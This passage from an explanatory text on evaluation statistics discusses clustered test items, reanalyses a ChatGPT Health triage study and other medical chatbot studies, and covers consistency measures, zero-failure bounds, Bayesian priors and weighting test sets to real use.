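Published values of *r* vary widely and can be very high in tests that generate many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, derives about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, which gives a design effect of about 40. Several thousand questions therefore gave about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error for a model scoring 75% rose from 1.2 points to 7.5. When *DiagnosticIQ* compared the closest pairs of top models rule by rule, none of the four differences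 was statistically significant.

Running the same item again may add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings of the same item (*r*) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

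In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt were only modestly correlated (0.258), but with 20 answers per prompt, this gives a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 answers therefore provide about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Repeats are sometimes too few to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined votes from Arena, where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. Prompts seldom recur there, and allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors.

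Clusters can even help when comparing models. Every model in *Who Gets Named* answered the same prompts, so a hard prompt was hard for all of them, and its difficulty largely cancelled out when they were compared. Applying a design effect would have widened the uncertainty on those comparisons when it should have been narrowed. A test set can therefore be good for comparing models even if it is poor for estimating any one model's rate.

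### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it over the next few days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and *under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

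The team, based mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. That made 60 *vignettes*, or short descriptions of a patient. They then wrote 16 variants of every vignette by combining four factors:

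- the patient was Black or white
- the patient was a man or a woman
- the message did or didn't include a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious
- the message did or didn't mention an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance

The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each variant once, in a new conversation, and collected 960 responses. The tool had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct levels, and their agreement was very high (0.90, where 1 is perfect). They accepted only one level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

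Most public attention went to the emergency results. The tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentioned the 960 interactions and said the tool had under-triaged "more than half" of the cases that needed emergency care, but also that it generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly.

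The 51.6% is 33 responses out of 64. Only four of the 30 vignettes with a single correct level were emergencies, and they came from just two scenarios. One patient had a worsening asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the count for each vignette:

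| Scenario | Version | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. To estimate *r*, treat each scenario as a cluster of 32 responses. The under-triage rates are 0.875 for asthma and 0.156 for ketoacidosis, with an overall rate of 0.516. The usual estimate compares the *mean squares*, which measure how much the results vary between clusters and within them:

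MS(between) = 32 × [(0.875 − 0.516)² + (0.156 − 0.516)²] / (2 − 1) ≈ 8.27

MS(within) = 32 × [0.875 × 0.125 + 0.156 × 0.844] / (64 − 2) ≈ 0.124

*r* = [MS(between) − MS(within)] / [MS(between) + 31 × MS(within)] ≈ 0.67

The design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.67, or about 21.8. Dividing the 64 responses by 21.8 gives 2.9, so they carry about as much information about emergencies in general as three independent cases would.

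Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a Wilson interval of 39.6% to 63.4%. Using an effective sample size of 2.9 widens it to about 13% to 88%. Even that may be too narrow, because two scenarios are far too few to estimate *r* well. A standard interval calculated from the two scenario averages would include every rate from 0% to 100%.

The two versions of a scenario could arguably be treated as separate clusters, since test results clearly mattered for the ketoacidosis patient. With four clusters of 16, *r* is 0.62, the effective sample size is about six, and the interval runs from roughly 20% to 82%. More variants would hardly have narrowed either interval, because with two scenarios and a correlation of 0.67, the effective sample size can't exceed three. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a replication that varied the answer format,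 Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes when each is counted once, in its plainest variant.

Before the study was published, one of its reviewers questioned whether four emergency vignettes could support so large a claim, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the small sample limited the precision of the rate, but answered that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. In the next round, the same reviewer objected that the tool hadn't faced 960 tests if the variations barely affected its answers. The researchers agreed that the 960 responses weren't 960 independent clinical scenarios.

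The team also added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). Each had two versions, with 16 variants of each version, for 128 more responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them. Pooling all six emergency scenarios would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17.2%. Neither rate is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which scenarios the team chose. The team ran the added tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between.

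Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. Its explanations of the asthma case fit this, since they mention early signs of breathing trouble but play them down because the patient can still speak in full sentences. But the evidence for a general pattern is weak, because the tool sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses. The study gives strong evidence of unsafe advice for one asthma patient across changes of race, sex and circumstances.

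According to the article, nobody has tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. Its other stated limits are that the researchers used written vignettes rather than real patients, forced the tool to pick a single level, and tested it at only one point in time. OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

### What the sixteen variants were for

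The variants were a sensible way to test whether race, sex, a friend's remark or an obstacle to care changes the advice. Each vignette appeared with and without each factor, so its difficulty was the same on both sides of the comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues also allowed for clustering in these tests by resampling whole vignettes in their bootstrap and using a regression model with a separate baseline for each vignette.

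Only the misleading remarks had a significant effect. Among vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without one. The results on race were inconclusive. The tool under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

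Results for individual fields of medicine have the same weakness as the emergency figure. The supplement reports over-triage, meaning advice to seek more urgent care than necessary, in 96.9% of gastrointestinal responses, but all 32 gastrointestinal responses concern one young adult with rectal bleeding. According to the supplement, most fields contain too few vignettes to compare.

To test suicide warnings, the team wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts in two versions each, which gave 14 vignettes with 16 variants apiece. They checked whether a banner with a link to a crisis line appeared, and reported the result by vignette. The banner appeared in all variants of two vignettes, in some variants of two others, and in none of the remaining ten. The correlation within a vignette is 0.83, so the 224 responses carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Reporting that the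 banner appeared for four of 14 vignettes therefore describes the evidence much better than a percentage of 224 responses.

### What repeated runs measure

Repeats do help show whether a model answers a case equally well each time. A single run can't distinguish the consistent assistant described earlier, which always fails the same 3% of cases, from the erratic one, which fails each case 3% of the time.

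Two measures can. *Consistency*, written pass^*k*, is the chance that a model gets a case right in all of *k* separate attempts, while pass@*k* is the chance that it does so in at least one. If *xᵢ* is the chance of a right answer to case *i* on a single attempt, then

pass^*k* = average of *xᵢᵏ*

pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *xᵢ*)*ᵏ*

| | Always fails the same 3% of cases | Fails every case 3% of the time |
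|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | 97% | over 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 97% | 88.5% |
| pass^10 | 97% | 73.7% |
| Cases out of 300 that fail at least once in four runs | 9 | about 34 |

The 88.5% figure is 0.97⁴. The medicine company could run its 300 cases four times to tell which kind of assistant it has. Either kind would give about 36 wrong answers out of 1,200, but one would give them on nine cases and the other on about 34.

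The company would have to handle the two differently. If the same nine questions always fail, its staff can look at what they have in common, correct the assistant's instructions or have it refer such questions to a pharmacist. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for repeated runs partly for this reason, since developers can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that change from run to run. If the company ran the erratic assistant five times on each question and took the majority answer, the failure rate would drop from 3% to about 0.03%, but voting would not help the assistant with fixed failures.

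Counting failures by test case can give a different impression of risk than counting them by response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. One of the four did so in only about half of the responses sampled. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

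If the assistant gets a case right in four of five runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed, is 20%, because only one of the five ways to pick four of those runs contains no failure. Calculating 0.8⁴ instead gives a biased estimate of 41%. A few runs also can't establish that any one case is safe. If the assistant gets a question wrong 3% of the time, it will still answer correctly four times in a row in 88.5% of tests.

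### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in late November, presents a benchmark that tests whether models can solve elementary problems every time. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

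Kelly and colleagues started with social-media posts that showed leading models failing at simple things. They assembled 500 trial prompts from these and other sources, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and then wrote new seed prompts for each skill. A seed had to test one skill, be easy for people to solve and explain, and make a model's failure look absurd. It also had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each.

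Of the 18 models tested on the finished exam, the top five got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single attempt. When every attempt at every variant in a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five solved every family at least once, so they had the necessary abilities but applied them inconsistently. The weakest model scored 18.6% on the strict measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than with text and symbols.

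Part of the drop from about 97% to 85.8% is simple arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 88.5% of the time. If the failures had been confined to a few families that the models always got wrong, the strict score would have stayed close to 97%. Instead, the top five models made at least one error in an average of about 19 of the 136 families.

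Those 136 families are also the natural unit for calculating a margin of error. If each family counts as one independent case, the best strict score, 92.4%, has a Wilson interval of roughly 87% to 96%.

The team selected the seeds for errors, so none of these figures is a failure rate for easy questions in general. A prompt that fails 3% of the time has a 46% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts, but the exam excludes by design any easy question that models always answer correctly. Selecting for errors makes the exam more sensitive to inconsistency, but the results don't show that a leading model fails one simple task in seven.

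### Consistency in agents

Inconsistency matters more when a model acts for its user, because one bad step can spoil the whole task. Such a model, called an *agent*, uses software tools to do things like change an airline booking or issue a refund. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The τ-bench set originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

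Each agent attempted every task five times. To measure what they call outcome consistency, the team used the formula

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Unlike pass^*k*, this measure gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time. It's meant to be separate from accuracy, so it makes sense only alongside an accuracy figure. Five attempts also make agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time at random deserves a score of 0, but on average it would get 0.2.

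Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever that was possible. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their behaviour varies more. Another possible reason is that a weak model can earn a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time.

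One of the study's robustness tests compared accuracy on the original instructions with accuracy on five rewordings that meant the same thing. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Results on different wordings are therefore not perfectly correlated, and the correlation differs from model to model. The medicine company can't assume that an assistant that passes one wording of the warfarin question will pass the other nine.

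Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. That conclusion depends on how the team weighted its measures, because calibration (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) improved noticeably while consistency did not. It also depends on two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks produce 130 results but still test only 26 tasks. If an agent reliably solves 21 of them and reliably fails the other five, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on similar customer-service tasks is about 62% to 91%, and more attempts at the same 26 would not narrow it.

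## What a run without failures says about rare ones

Repeating the same cases also can't reveal a failure that none of them triggers. Suppose all nine of the medicine assistant's mistakes were harmless, such as a wrong tablet colour or an outdated brand name. The company could then add that its assistant gave no dangerous answer in 300 cases. This is weak evidence about dangers that arise once in thousands of questions, even if the 300 cases are independent random draws from real use, but users may find it more reassuring than "97% reliable".

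### The bound after zero failures

Let *p* be the share of users' questions that get a dangerous answer. A random question avoids one with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent questions all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

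For 300 cases this is 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives a version that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of it because some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule for more than 30 cases; with fewer, it overstates the bound.

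| Cases, all without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

This bound is one-sided. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the 97% score allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Allowing 2.5% here would give a bound of about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% for 300 cases.

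If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a week, the company can rule out a rate of more than about 100 dangerous answers a week at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 50.

### Twelve urgent calls and five emergencies

Medical studies of language models often report perfect results on very few emergencies. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge how urgently cancer patients need care when they phone about side effects. A junior gynaecologist invented 20 calls, using a triage guide from the UK Oncology Nursing Society. Three consultants rated 12 of the calls Red, meaning that a doctor should see the patient as soon as possible. In September 2026 the team gave each call once to each of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians.

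All three models recommended urgent assessment for all 12 Red calls. With 12 cases, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is 22%. A model that missed one urgent call in ten would still get all 12 right 28% of the time. The 36 correct answers don't lower the bound for any single model, since all three answered the same 12 calls.

Psilopatis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT was right in all ten scenarios where doctors would have sent the patient to an emergency department. Even if ChatGPT's failure rate was the same in both studies, 22 combined cases without a failure only show that the rate is probably below about 13%.

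Psilopatis and colleagues note that the urgent cases were few and fairly clear-cut, and write that the lack of errors "should not be interpreted as evidence of reliable emergency recognition" in routine practice. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the models "reliably flagged" unambiguous emergencies, though they also call the study small.

In a smaller study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) compared chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the English health service's advice line. Brown wrote ten patient descriptions, five of them emergencies: a pulmonary embolism, acute glaucoma, an ectopic pregnancy, a stroke and sepsis. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five patients to the emergency department. The NHS checker missed the glaucoma and offered that patient a call from a nurse.

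Five emergencies with no misses give an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate, and the NHS checker's one miss in five gives an upper bound of 66%. The study therefore can't establish which is safer. If a chatbot and the checker were equally likely to miss an emergency and their results differed on only one case, the chatbot would do better on that case half the time.

Gemini's perfect result also depends on a scoring choice. For the ectopic pregnancy, it suggested the emergency department along with less urgent options, and Brown scored each answer by its most urgent option. Under a stricter rule, Gemini would have scored four out of five, the same as the NHS checker. Brown calls the work a pilot, notes that each description was tested only once per chatbot, and concludes that current models aren't reliable enough to use alone.

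Both bounds are generous to the models, because they treat hand-written emergencies as if they were a random sample of real ones.

### How many clean cases a low rate requires

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of failure-free cases that would support a claim that the failure rate is below *p*:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The number of tests that must all pass to rule out a given failure rate, with a given confidence, rises tenfold whenever that rate falls tenfold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also gives the exact numbers for tests of harmful behaviour.

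| Failure rate | Clean cases needed to support a lower rate | Chance that 300 random cases contain no such failure | Chance that 3,000 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.7% | 97.0% |

If one input in 1,000 triggers a failure, there is a 74% chance that none of the company's 300 cases will trigger it. Public safety tests have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines eight of them, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model that fails on one input in 1,000 would have a 12% chance of passing that test without a failure.

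These are minimum sizes, because they assume no failures. If one failure turns up, supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases, and with two it takes about 6,300. An assistant's true failure rate must also be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of a run without failures. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 2,995 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. A company that wants to test for a rate of 1 in 1,000 should plan for more than 3,000 cases.

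The 95% standard is only a convention. Another approach is to calculate how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that dangerous answers occur once in 1,000 questions or once in 2,000. Each clean case multiplies the odds on the worse rate by (1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005). After 300 clean cases, those odds have fallen only from 1 to 0.86, which lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 46%. If the candidate rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 300 cases would lower it to 18%.

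*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this calculation to defend tests of a few hundred items against people who consider them worthless. For harms that occur about once in 100 attempts, a clean run of that size is substantial evidence. For rarer harms, the number of clean cases needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one would need 9,204 clean cases to accept that the rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

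Whether such rates matter depends on how many people use the product. According to the research firm Sacra, an OpenAI executive said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them sent one message a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would happen 12,000 times a week. A test of 300 random messages would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

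### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They argued that nobody could show in advance that complex software meets such a requirement. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

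The argument starts from the premise that software fails because of faults in its design, which cause failures when the program meets a particular, often obscure, combination of inputs. Engineers can overload a mechanical part, which wears out or breaks under load, and infer how it will hold up in normal use. Testers generally have no equivalent way to make a program fail sooner, so they have to run it on realistic inputs and wait.

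Observing a failure takes, on average, about as long as the mean time between failures. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

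Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the wait. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

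The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. An engineer would therefore have to test the combined system for as long as before to show that joint failures are rare enough.

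If these premises hold, testing alone can't show that software meets the strictest requirements. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much failure-free testing someone can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

Language models have an advantage here because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for real users. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft target. The medicine company could likewise put 300,000 questions to its assistant fairly quickly, if it could get that many realistic ones.

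Someone must then decide whether each answer is dangerous. Butler and Finelli already noted that checking the output can take longer than producing it, and by 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had moved much of the doubt from the number of tests to the means of judging them. If a judge model recognises only a share *q* of the dangerous answers and flags none in *n* cases, the bound rises from 3/*n* to

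*p* ≈ 3/(*nq*)

A judge that catches half the dangerous answers therefore doubles the bound. The judge may also tend to miss dangerous answers to the questions that the assistant finds hard, just as the separately written programs failed together. In that case *q* would be lower for the assistant's real mistakes than for the obvious ones the company used to check the judge.

### What prior evidence can add

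A Bayesian would reply that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. The company may have results from an earlier version of its assistant, or a separate safeguard that it has tested thoroughly. If this evidence already makes a high failure rate unlikely, fewer clean cases should be enough.

A convenient way to express a prior belief about a failure rate is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that it is like having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. After *n* further cases without a failure, the belief becomes

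*p* | data ~ Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*)

The table applies this to the 12 urgent calls. The flat prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The optimistic prior has an average failure rate of 1%.

| Prior | 95% upper bound before the test | 95% upper bound after 12 clean cases | Expected failure rate after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
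| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

An optimist can thus say, with 95% probability, that the model misses fewer than 3% of urgent calls. But the optimist could have said almost the same before the test, which lowered the bound by only 0.3 percentage points because it added just 12 clean cases to a prior equivalent to 99.

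With a flat prior, a model that passes 300 cases without a failure has only about an even chance of passing the next 300 without one. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same rule for running time. After a system has run for any period without failure, someone who started with no prior knowledge should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing.

Winkler and colleagues still favour informed priors, partly because the supposedly neutral ones give different results when there are no failures. The flat prior and the Jeffreys prior also both put a 50% chance on the failure rate being above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a product ready for testing. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent harmed about 15 patients in 10,000 (0.15%). By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could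 be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

They also warn against treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations, because too high a false-positive rate makes an illness look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out below 2%. When the three statisticians estimated the rate from the test results and medical advice, her chance came out at 5.3%.

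The prior is hard to justify. The contrast-agent result depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, and a new language model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody expects. Littlewood and Strigini found that an engineer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins. Past success is a weak basis for such a belief. If all *n* systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the engineer had no earlier view of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

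A method called *conservative Bayesian inference* makes the prior's contribution explicit. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask an assessor for just a few numbers rather than a complete distribution. The main ones are a target failure rate ε and the assessor's confidence θ that the product already meets it. They then use whichever prior fits those numbers and is least favourable to the claim. When there are no failures, that prior gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above the claimed bound *p*. To reach confidence *c* that the rate is no higher than *p*, the number of clean tests is approximately

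*n* ≈ ln[(*c*/(1 − *c*)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Without a prior, supporting this claim with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles with no deaths. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than without a prior.

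Suppose the medicine company wants 95% confidence that dangerous answers are rarer than 1 in 1,000, and its target was 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the assistant meets the target | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

The objection is clearest in the last row, where a company that is already 95% sure needs no test at all. A sceptic who doesn't share that confidence has no reason to accept the claim. Even the reduction to 750 cases requires the company to be 90% sure of a rate that would take about 300,000 cases without a failure to demonstrate.

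Zhao and colleagues suggest getting prior confidence from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The medicine company could similarly use a program that looks up drug combinations in a database and blocks any answer that recommends a dangerous one. That would justify some confidence that the system won't recommend combinations known to be dangerous, but not that it won't miss a heart attack. Zhao and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

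A prior about the failure rate also doesn't establish why a run had no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers the possibility that the results are so strongly correlated that one success almost guarantees the next. A few early failures followed by many successes can give an assessor more confidence than a perfect record, because they show that the results can differ. The procedure for producing test cases may also never generate the inputs on which the system fails, in which case more cases from it won't help.

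## How missing kinds of case limit the result

The bounds on rare failures assume that every case is a random draw from real use. In a random set of 300 cases, a kind of question that makes up 1% of use would have only a 5% chance of being absent. But the medicine company's staff wrote their 300 cases themselves, and if none of them thought of breastfeeding, the set has no questions about it. The probability of such an omission can't be calculated from the number of cases.

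### How the mix of cases changes the score

Divide the population of use into kinds of case. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of use, and the assistant gets a share *a*ₖ of those questions right, then

accuracy in use = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

A test score is the same sum with the test set's shares in place of the real ones. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of routine questions right but only 80% of emergencies. On a set that is half routine and half emergencies, it scores 89.5%. If 2% of users' questions are emergencies, its accuracy in use is

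0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 80% = 98.6%

The second figure is the right one for average accuracy, but it doesn't show that the assistant misses one emergency in five. In a week of 10,000 questions, that means it misses 40 of the 200 emergencies.

Writing more emergencies than users would send makes accuracy on them easier to measure. A random 300 questions would include about six emergencies, too few to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 95%, whereas 150 written ones would give a margin of error of about six points either side. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in triage, balanced its 9,368 vignettes across five levels of urgency and eight groups of complaints, even though it built them from real hospital records. Such a set is good for measuring accuracy on each kind of case separately, but presenting the pooled result as accuracy in use would be misleading.

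Software engineers call the shares of each kind of case in real use an *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. In its experiments, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o averaged 44.6% on two sets of programming tasks and 73.1% on two sets of reading questions. With those averages, accuracy would be about 47% for someone whose tasks were 90% programming and 10% reading questions, and about 70% for someone with the reverse mix.

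A company that knows how often each kind of case occurs in use can correct for the test's mix by weighting the model's accuracy on each kind by that kind's share of use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this and suggests taking the shares from usage logs. According to the formulas in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), the correction is valid under two conditions. Accuracy within each kind must be the same in use as in the test, and every kind that occurs in use must also occur in the test. The first condition fails if the emergencies that staff write for the test are easier than real ones.

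Each kind of case's share of real use is often the hardest number to get. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they used the sizes of their benchmarks instead, which they say wouldn't be suitable for a real product.

### A set in which half the patients are emergencies

For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about ten urological conditions, such as a twisted testicle or an infected, blocked kidney. In August 2026 they ran each vignette three times on each of six chatbots, which produced 900 responses. Two urologists judged whether each response sent the patient to the emergency department, to an ordinary appointment or home to monitor their symptoms. The chatbots chose the right level of care in 89.1% of responses.

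Of the 50 vignettes, 25 were emergencies. The team wrote both urgent and milder cases for every condition, so that a model couldn't succeed just by reacting to the name of a disease. They warn that with this mix, a rule that always recommended the emergency department would score 50% and miss no emergencies, but would send the other 25 patients there unnecessarily.

People who ask a chatbot about urinary symptoms are probably less ill than this on average. The study's published counts are detailed enough to recalculate four of the models' scores for a different mix of patients. The last column below uses an invented mix in which 5% of patients need the emergency department, 35% need an appointment and 60% can stay at home.

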